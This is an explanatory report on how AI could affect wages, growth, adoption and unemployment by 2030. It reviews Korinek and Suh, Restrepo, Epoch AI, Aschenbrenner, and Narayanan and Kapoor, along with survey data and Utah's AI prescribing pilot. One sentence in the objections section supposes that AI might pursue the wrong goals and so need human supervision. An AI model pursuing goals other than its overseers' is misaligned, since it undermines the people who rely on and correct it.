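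Whether wages can rise for ever depends on the most complex tasks. Suppose human work has no maximum complexity, so the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year but never reaches zero. The outcome then depends on how fast capital can grow in the long run. With Korinek and Suh's values, that is

(0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18 percent a year,

where 0.5 is *A*, 0.04 is people's impatience, 0.1 is depreciation and 2 measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption.

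- If the human share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, capital can't keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain.
- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages rise, but faster automation makes them rise more slowly.
- Up to 9 percent, wages grow at twice the rate of automation.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining tasks each year since 1950. In this model, firms could automate tasks several times faster and workers would still gain, if savers built up capital at a pace no large economy has sustained.

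If human work has a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh consider this case because the human brain has finite computing power.

### The simulated paths

Korinek and Suh based their dates for full automation on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Path | Tasks left to people | Output growth | Wages |
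|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never reach zero | About 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| 20 years to full automation | Reach zero in year 20 | Settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| 5 years to full automation | Reach zero in year 5 | Takes off earlier, settles at 18% a year | Collapse after about 3 years |

On the five-year path, wages collapse when machines can do about 84 percent of tasks. If that path began at the end of 2026, wages would collapse around the end of 2029.

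On both of the faster paths, the wage ends at 0.50, 64 percent below its starting level. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists a fall of about 85 percent for the 20-year path, but that figure comes from a separate example in Korinek and Suh's paper, with ten units of capital per worker and σ = 0.2.

The 18 percent growth rate follows from the chosen value of *A*. If *A* were 0.3, growth would settle at 8 percent. The simulations also hold *A* fixed, so wages stay flat after the collapse while output grows rapidly. When Korinek and Suh let AI also automate research, *A* and wages both rise. Workers might then be poorer for a few years and richer afterwards, though still with a shrinking share of income.

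### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines where such an economy ends up in the long run. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. Some work may take so much computing to reproduce that nobody automates it.

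Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it or becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Bottleneck work is still called that after AI has learned to do it.

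AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If any of it were left to people alone, it would hold back the economy, because the amount of human work is more or less fixed while computing keeps growing. This is true even of the work people are relatively best at, which the theory of comparative advantage might suggest they should keep.

From then on, a worker's pay depends on how much computing they save:

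wage = price of computing × computing needed to reproduce the worker's most demanding task.

Suppose that chasing side letters is the part of a paralegal's job that takes AI the most computing, and that the computing for a year of this work costs $30,000. The paralegal would specialise in chasing side letters and earn $30,000. No firm would pay more, and competition between firms would stop them from paying less. People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

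Because this ceiling doesn't rise with output, the labour share tends to zero. It can't exceed

human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing).

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all the world's computers and up to 10^54 for the distant future. At the low estimate, eight billion brains together perform nearly 10^26 operations a second. Even if the world's computers had a hundred times the capacity Restrepo gives, people would still supply more than 99 percent of the combined total. The vanishing labour share is therefore a long-run result and does not imply a collapse by 2030.

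For 2030, the path automation takes matters more than where it ends. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some groups of workers fare worse for a time. If computing is plentiful and know-how is the limit, each breakthrough affects the labour market at once, and workers take an immediate pay cut when the last of their tasks that AI could not do is automated.

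### Where the two models agree and differ

In both models, once machines can do all the essential work, a person's wage equals the value of the machine capacity needed to do the same work. That wage is above zero, but it stops rising as output grows, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines.

The models seem to differ on whether workers end up worse off than before. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. His reasoning is that a small group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce everything the old way and earn the old wages, so wages outside can't be lower. But in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages fall by 64 percent.

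The two models reach different results because their workers start with different resources. Restrepo's economy before AGI runs on human skill alone, so a zone without AI needs nothing from outside. Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each, and the rent on a unit rises from 0.16 to 0.50 when machines can do everything. A zone without AI would have to pay that rent too, and couldn't afford the old wages. The models agree if workers have no capital, because people working without it in Korinek and Suh's economy earn 0.50, the same as after full automation. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources, but expects AI to help expand their supply too. Today's workers rely on buildings, machines and land, so the proof is less reassuring for them than it appears.

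They also differ on growth. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as computing does, or somewhat faster if AI also does science. In that case, if computing grew by 30 percent a year, output might grow by about 40 percent, using an estimate of research productivity from *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit in Restrepo's model, but it does in Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, where output becomes infinite in a finite time. Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, whereas Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build more machines, which make it richer still. The steady growth in Restrepo's model therefore follows from an assumption about computing and isn't evidence against explosive growth.

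### Replacing cognitive work only

In both models, machines eventually do physical work too. That is unlikely by 2030, when robots may still be too expensive for almost all of it. A more relevant case is AI that replaces office workers while people keep building, cooking and nursing.

Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case, in which a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks to people. Wages collapse as they do on the five-year path, but investment then catches up, labour becomes scarce again around year 9, and wages start to rise. A collapse in pay around 2030 could therefore be temporary, although it would last about six years.

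Epoch AI has estimated what would happen if AI automated only remote work, which people can do entirely from home with a computer. The analysis used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label every task in O*NET, and the model labeled 34 percent as remote. That is well below the 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations, because managers and salespeople do much of their work in person. All five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13 percent of occupations, so even AI that did every remote task perfectly would fully replace workers in few occupations.

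The effect on GDP depends mainly on how well remote work can substitute for work in person. Epoch AI's pessimistic value for this elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, taken from studies of food and other goods, and its optimistic value is 10. Epoch AI assumes that half of the displaced workers move to in-person tasks and that digital workers multiply the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000. GDP then doubles in the pessimistic case and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one, which Epoch AI considers more likely. Over a decade, those increases would mean annual growth of about 7 percent in the pessimistic case and more than 25 percent in the optimistic one.

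The same formula gives wages. The table shows each value as a multiple of its starting level, assuming a hundredfold increase in remote work.

| σ between remote and in-person work | GDP | Pay for in-person work | Pay for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 26 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 31 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Nurses and builders do best when σ is near 1. At lower values, the economy doesn't grow enough to raise their pay much further. At higher values, remote work increasingly replaces theirs. Remote workers lose almost all their pay when σ is low, because the economy has far more remote work than it can use. Their pay holds up better when σ is high, but probably not for long, because firms would keep adding digital workers until pay for remote work fell to the cost of the computing, as in Restrepo's model.

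The case for a high σ is weak. Epoch AI points out that US GDP fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers started working from home. But many of them did the same tasks at home rather than substituting remote tasks for in-person ones. A doctor who sees patients by video shows that consultations can be done remotely, but hasn't replaced an operation with extra consultations. Epoch AI acknowledges this reading and replies that, if it is right, more than 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely, which would also make the gains large.

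Its other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, and a correction for unpublished results suggests about 4. But skilled workers such as surgeons do much of their work in person, so these estimates are only a loose guide to how easily remote work can replace in-person work. Estimates from the weak-links research are much lower, about 0.3, though they compare tasks that are more closely connected than remote and in-person work across a whole economy. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems easier to defend than 10, and would imply an eventual gain of between twofold and sixfold, with physical work as the main remaining limit.

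### How many digital workers the chips could run

A hundredfold increase in remote labour would take billions of digital workers, each of which would need computing power. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) makes a rough estimate by comparing the number of tokens GPT-5 could process in a day with the number a person "processes" in a working day.

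1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running its models. That is enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, from the number of ChatGPT messages, gave about 20 trillion. Combining them gave a median of 19 trillion.
2. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.
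3. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. A working day would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining the two conversions produced a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of an AI's tokens equal an hour of human thought. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

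The 7 million could work only on tasks GPT-5 was able to do, so the estimate measures the supply of computing, not the number of jobs at risk. The cost comparison in the same Epoch AI analysis is more worrying for workers. It puts an hour of debugging at $50 to $100 for a software engineer and $1 to $10 for GPT-5. If AI could do the engineer's whole job at that price, Restrepo's ceiling on the engineer's pay would be well below the current American average of about $38 an hour.

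A year later, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that memory chips shipped across the industry through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent can run 168 hours a week, so if each worked at a person's pace, those using leading models could fill roughly 140 to 720 million full-time positions, compared with an American labour force of about 165 million. The earlier figure of 7 million isn't directly comparable because it covered one company's existing chips and counted workers by the day.

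The chips will also have other uses. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. If that continues, computing will become more expensive than it would otherwise be, which would raise the ceiling on wages under Restrepo's formula. Companies could build chips faster, but spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI expects that further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

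### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. All three arguments depend on AI that can broadly replace human labour.

For much of history, more people meant more inventions, which produced enough food for still more people, and growth accelerated. That loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. One argument is that AI could restart it, because extra output could be used to make more AI workers, who would find more ideas. Ideas get harder to find, but by the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu use, growth still accelerates if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by at least 60 percent. Economists usually assume it would double output.

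Growth could also explode without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. Let *c* be the cost in dollars of building an AI system that does one person's work, and *s* the share of output that the economy invests. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if

*c* ≤ 150,000 × *s*^(10 ÷ 7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power. At that value, the economy would have to invest 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, *c* rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would lower the required investment, but the argument depends heavily on the brain's computing power, which neuroscientists can't estimate precisely.

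Their remaining argument is that automating most tasks quickly would produce a burst of growth, even if the growth didn't last. With σ at 0.5, automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. This argument depends on robots more than the others do, because if AI automated only the 34 percent of tasks that can be done remotely, output would rise by a factor of 2.3 by the same calculation.

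In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Progress since then is a reason to expect capable AI sooner. Their arguments show that such growth is possible once AI can replace labour broadly, but they are not evidence that it will happen by 2030.

### Objections to explosive growth

Land and energy will eventually limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these limits are distant. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Output could grow a hundredfold before land ran short, which would take almost 18 years at 30 percent growth a year.

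The reply covers how much energy exists, but not how fast anyone can build power stations. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent and peaked at about 15 percent, so the threshold is twice the best precedent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to speed up construction, but it would have to do so before there were enough robots to do the building, so this objection is much stronger for 2030 than for 2100.

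Scarce resources would also hurt workers. Korinek and Suh added to their model a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even on their business-as-usual path, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

Governments could also restrict AI, for example by limiting the training of large models or requiring a person in every courtroom and hospital. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, because the gains from breaking them would be enormous and better software keeps making capable AI cheaper to train. They cite England's bans on the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and England had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. But the smuggling began in the 1780s, so the example is also consistent with decades of delay. A rule that held for only four years would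 be enough to change the outcome in 2030.

Even without new rules, people may have to supervise AI because it makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goals. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this could prevent explosive growth if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and σ were about a third, since output could then rise at most eightfold. They consider both values pessimistic, although Jones and Tonetti use a similar σ.

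In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell raised a more recent objection, about the loop between AI and ideas. He argued that millions of virtual researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their number, because someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. This is the problem of task integration applied to research. A true drop-in replacement would integrate tasks as well as people do, but people have never coordinated millions of researchers on one problem.

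Finally, customers may want a human to do the work. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts that many people would insist on a human one. Restrepo also argues that parents wouldn't deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. This is convincing when people want a result, such as a cure, but less so when the person is part of what they want, as with a priest or a live musician.

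Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and show that enough of them can keep wages rising even when machines could do everything. Law or custom has to keep machines out of these jobs, because if AI is allowed to compete for them, its cost again caps the pay. Reserving work for people also becomes more expensive as AI improves. On the 20-year path, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding back automation around year 14. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had.

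## How quickly capable systems come into use

General drop-in replacements would be more capable than narrow superhuman systems and may also spread much faster. Firms have to reorganise their work to use a narrow system, but they could put a drop-in replacement into a vacant job without reorganising.

The speed of adoption could matter as much as the date when each system arrives. Suppose a tool released in 2024 spreads at a steady rate and takes ten years to reach everyone who will ever use it. By 2030 it would have reached 60 percent of them. A drop-in replacement for cognitive labour released in 2028 that spreads steadily over three years would have reached 67 percent of its eventual users by then. If the replacement also took ten years, it would have reached only 20 percent, and most of its effects would come in the 2030s.

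### The drop-in argument

The argument and the phrase "drop-in remote worker" go back to *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. He released it in June 2024. The chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* sets out the reasoning:

1. Language models are clever enough to do a good part of many jobs, but they resemble a new employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company.
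2. Three improvements would fix this. Models could absorb a company's documents and message history. They could work on a problem for the equivalent of months, by producing millions of tokens of reasoning instead of hundreds. They could also use a computer as a person does, including email and video calls.
3. A model with all three could join a company, message its colleagues and go away for weeks to finish a project.
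4. Models without them need a lot of "schlep", meaning the tedious work of changing workflows and building software around the model. A drop-in worker needs much less.
5. The schlep may take longer than the improvements. Firms would then still be fitting in the earlier models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the economic value of AI would jump.

Aschenbrenner thought AI was on course to automate essentially all remote jobs by 2027. As that year approaches, AI has become much better at using computers and at long unsupervised work, but it still falls short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Absorbing a company's knowledge may be harder than either. Tawil points out that people learn from nearly every interaction at work, while a model doesn't update itself from its users' feedback. A model also can't learn a law firm's unwritten knowledge by reading every message the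 firm has ever sent.

Step 4 is true almost by definition, since a system that required firms to reorganise wouldn't be a drop-in replacement. The argument depends on whether such a system will exist soon and whether the need to reorganise is what delays adoption. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) questions the assumptions behind the 2027 date. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject, because he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essay (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis).

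The argument could also be partly self-fulfilling. A firm that needs three years to rebuild its work around a tool has good reason not to start if it expects a drop-in worker in two. If many firms thought this way, tools would spread more slowly and the later jump would be larger.

### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case against a jump is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

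Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers. They could only learn how to do this by experimenting.

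Generative AI spread faster than personal computers did, but this is weak evidence that technology now spreads faster. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. A computer was a major purchase, while anyone can try a chatbot for little or nothing. Most people also used generative AI rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that the 40 percent of adults who used it in August 2024 did so for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

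They also give reasons why AI in particular might spread slowly. Organisations rely on tacit knowledge, which people never write down, so AI developers may have to learn what works separately in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much of that learning they can share.

Regulation and fear of liability slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis warning tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing could reflect a diagnosis the doctor had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because their makers couldn't safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. Cruise, one of the more aggressive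 companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo.

These examples are stronger evidence about dangerous work than about ordinary office work. A paralegal's mistake can be expensive, but a partner can usually catch it before the deal closes, and no regulator has to approve the software.

### What a drop-in replacement would change

The electricity example doesn't settle whether adoption will be fast or slow. Factory owners saved little by installing electric motors in the old layout, but an employer might save most of a salary by putting a drop-in worker into an existing office, if AI could do the whole job as cheaply as it already does some programming. The employer would have a reason to act at once, even if the larger gains from redesigning the office took decades.

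Other delays have nothing to do with redesign. The table compares them for a law firm or a similar office.

| Source of delay | Narrow superhuman system | General drop-in replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning the work | Necessary for most of the gain | Optional at first |
| Tacit knowledge | Stays with the staff | The system has to learn it at each firm, though it could then share it with every copy there |
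| Proof of reliability | Staff can check it one task at a time | Takes longer, because nobody has an answer key for a whole job |
| Liability | A person signs off on the work | Unclear if nobody signs off |
| Licensing | Minor, if a licensed person makes the decision | Blocks the system wherever the law requires a professional |
| Trust | Clients still deal with people | Clients and colleagues have to accept dealing with AI |
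| Computing | Enough for selected tasks | Enough for whole jobs |

A drop-in replacement would therefore remove much of the delay from reorganisation but make it harder to settle who is responsible for the work. If AI replaced a paralegal, a partner would still answer for the work, as before. If it replaced the partner, a licensed lawyer would have to take responsibility, or the law would have to change. The remaining delays are likely to protect senior professionals for longer than their junior staff. Aschenbrenner also concedes that regulation and social choices could slow AI in law and medicine.

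*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. If that pattern holds, a drop-in replacement that arrived during a boom might at first mostly fill vacancies, and the layoffs would come with the next recession. Employment would therefore be a poor guide to how far the technology had spread.

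### How much work people do with AI

The adoption figures for the end of 2026 range from 2 percent to 53 percent because they count different things.

| What the figure counts in the United States | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25.0% |
| The same, for businesses with at least 250 employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
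| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | August 2026 | 32% |
| Employees who use it daily | August 2026 | 16% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people had help from generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The business figures come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest overall figure, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the figure for large businesses, averaged over six rounds of the survey. The figures for employees come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last three rows come from a survey of working-age adults summarised in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

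Growth in the Census figures is easy to overestimate because the survey question changed. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. That November, the Bureau stopped asking only about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. The current 25 percent is about 15 percentage points higher than the figure before the change, but only about 7 points higher than the figure just after it.

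The share of firms that use AI overstates the share of work people do with it, because a firm may count as a user even if only one employee drafts an advertisement with a chatbot. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 57 percent of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing.

Counting workers has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the 39.2 percent who used generative AI in a given week work average hours, they used it for about 16 percent of their working time, or 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. By their own estimates, it saved them a little over 2 hours. One input to Korinek and colleagues' model is adoption as a share of work, so hours are a better starting point than counts of firms or users.

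The share of firms using AI can also understate the share of people who work at such firms, because big firms use AI more and employ most workers. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) compares the 18 percent of firms that used AI in late 2025 with another survey, in which executives' answers implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Allen thinks most of the variation comes from differences in which firms the surveys sample and how they count them. But when the Census researchers weighted the 18 percent figure by employment, it rose only to 32 percent, so most of the gap probably has other causes, such as the wording of the questions and who answers them.

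The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40 percent. The underlying paper (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) notes that people doing very similar work differ a great deal in whether they use it. If one bookkeeper uses AI for invoices and another doesn't, AI's ability to process invoices can't fully explain who uses it.

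The Census results also support the claim that firms must reorganise before AI tools have large effects. Firms that use AI in more functions, and invest more in changing their operations for it, are more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Once these differences are accounted for, workers' use of AI in their own tasks has no significant link to job cuts. Few firms have made such extensive changes. Only 2 percent reported a decrease in employment from AI, and two thirds of users said they used it only to augment tasks. In Gallup's survey, 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

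At the recent pace, AI tools would still assist only a minority of work in 2030. The AI-assisted share of work hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in a little under two years. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 12 percent by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 19 percent.

These projections would miss a drop-in replacement almost entirely. They count the hours in which a person uses AI, so an agent that works unattended adds nothing to them. If an employer replaced a worker with AI, that worker would also drop out of the surveyed workforce. Data on firms' spending can show replacement that doesn't appear in surveys of workers.

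### Firms that replaced freelancers

Freelance work is a good test of the drop-in argument because clients could hand much of it to an AI system without reorganising. They have already separated the work from the rest of their business and written instructions for an outsider, and they wouldn't have to lay anyone off.

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied this with payment records from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The records came from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Stevens selected firms that had paid online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and tracked what they later spent on freelancers and on AI from OpenAI and Anthropic.

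The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

Those totals don't show that AI caused the fall, so Stevens used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how spending changed, before and after ChatGPT, at firms that had relied heavily on freelancers and at firms that had relied on them little. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy, cancels out. The amount of AI spending that goes with each dollar cut from freelancers is then

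rise in AI's share of spending ÷ fall in the marketplaces' share of spending.

Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with $0.03 more spending on AI. For a middle group of firms, the increase was $0.30, though that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure lies between the two.

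The exact saving is uncertain. A figure of $0.03 per dollar implies a saving of about 33-fold, but Stevens describes it as 20- to 25-fold. In the most exposed group, the marketplaces' share of spending fell by 15 percentage points and AI's rose by 0.8, which implies $0.05 per dollar, or about 19-fold. The $0.30 figure implies only about threefold. None of these figures includes spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, or the cost of staff who set up the AI and check its work.

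A more serious problem is how Stevens chose the groups. A firm that hired freelancers for one big project in spring 2022 would fall into the most exposed group, and would then cut its spending when the project ended even without AI. The most exposed firms had also spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, which suggests that their spending was already changing before ChatGPT. The estimates may therefore count some ordinary declines in spending as replacement by AI.

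They also don't show that AI did the same work. In July 2026, nearly a year after Stevens's data end, AI passed only about one in six of the Upwork projects in the Remote Labor Index. Firms probably replaced shorter and simpler jobs, had employees do the work with AI's help, or left some of it undone. Research that Stevens cites found that demand for freelance skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent.

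Even so, the results fit the drop-in argument better than the history of electricity does. Where firms could already hand work to an outsider, spending moved within about three years rather than several decades. But three years is a substantial part of the time left before 2030, and most cognitive workers are employees whose jobs include much that no one has written down. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one for every 800 people in the American labour force. The count understates replacement because it leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling, but there is no sign in it yet that employees are being replaced as freelancers were.

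### Utah's approval of AI prescribing

In medicine, the need for permission can delay the use of AI even for simple tasks. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

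The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The length of these stages depends on the number of patients, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily get through them faster. With ten patients a week, the first stage would last ten weeks and the second would end after almost a year. The stages also provide evidence that a laboratory test can't. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent.

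The pilot is evidence that a regulator can let AI act alone before laws everywhere allow it. But it covers only one company, one condition and one state. A drop-in replacement for a family doctor would need permission to treat hundreds of conditions, many of them far more dangerous than acne. States could approve several conditions at once, but finding 500 patients with a rare condition would take much longer.

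## Calculating output, wages and unemployment in 2030 from scenario assumptions

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek and colleagues combine AI capability and adoption in one model of the US economy and use it to calculate output, wages and unemployment in 2030. They published the formulas and an online version where anyone can enter their own assumptions.

The five economists work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and has a commercial interest in how people see AI's future. Not all the results serve that interest, since one scenario has nearly one in five office workers unemployed. Anthropic also sent a draft to outside economists, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, though it didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. The formulas are easy to check, but the inputs deserve more suspicion because most of the 2030 values are assumptions and one starting value comes from Anthropic's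 own data on Claude use.

### The five inputs

A scenario consists mainly of five numbers for the start of 2030:

- **Tasks affected (*m*)** is the share of all paid work that AI can help with or take over, with each task weighted by the wages employers pay for it. Only cognitive work counts, so *m* can't exceed 0.624, the share of workers in cognitive occupations.
- **Adoption (*d*)** is the share of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks, such as the share of contract reviews that law firms do with it.
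- **Gain per task (*a*)** is the natural logarithm of the rise in productivity each time someone uses AI. A value of 0.45 means that the same spending produces e^0.45 = 1.57 times as many contract reviews, so each review costs 36 percent less.
- **Automation share (ψ)** is the fraction of those uses in which AI does the work alone. In the rest it augments a worker.
- **New tasks (ρ)** is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates. At 0.25, four automated tasks lead to one new one.

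For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues set *m* at 0.14 and *d* at 0.10, which means AI takes part in 1.4 percent of work. Americans who answered the survey summarised by the FRED Blog reported help from generative AI in 6.3 percent of their work hours, more than four times as much. Part of the difference comes from Korinek and colleagues' estimate of *m*, which counts only tasks for which people already use Claude a good deal and gives assistive use half weight. They call the figure conservative.

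The evidence for the gain per task is stronger. Workers in the same survey said AI saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours. Per 100 work hours, they therefore did 8.5 hours' worth of work in 6.3 hours, which implies an *a* of 0.30. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios with values between 0.30 and 0.45.

The automation share comes from records of how people work with Claude. People hand over a task and let the model carry it out in about half of the use on Claude's chat site, and in about three quarters of the use when companies connect Claude to their own software. The number of new tasks has to be estimated from history. In the US, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as existing ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast over the next 30 years. This input has a large effect on workers' share of income. In a simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*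 (2026), that share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if they balance automation.

### From the inputs to productivity

For small changes, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) follows from Hulten's theorem, as in Acemoglu's estimate:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × *m* × *d* × *a*.

The labour share comes in because AI affects only work that people do, and that work accounts for 60 percent of costs. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of occasions and the gain is 0.45:

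0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The exact answer is 2.9 percent. Korinek and colleagues use the exact version for their results, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, because the approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

The automation share affects who gets paid, but it doesn't appear in the formula. If AI makes a contract review 36 percent cheaper, the saving is the same whether the AI works alone or helps a paralegal work faster.

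GDP rises by much more than TFP because automation also adds capital. When a law firm automates its contract reviews, it replaces a paralegal's hours with chips, electricity and software, and the paralegal moves to other work. The economy then has the same number of workers and more capital. In the middle scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI, and well over half of that gain comes from a capital stock that is 13.8 percent larger.

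### How the supply of capital divides the gain

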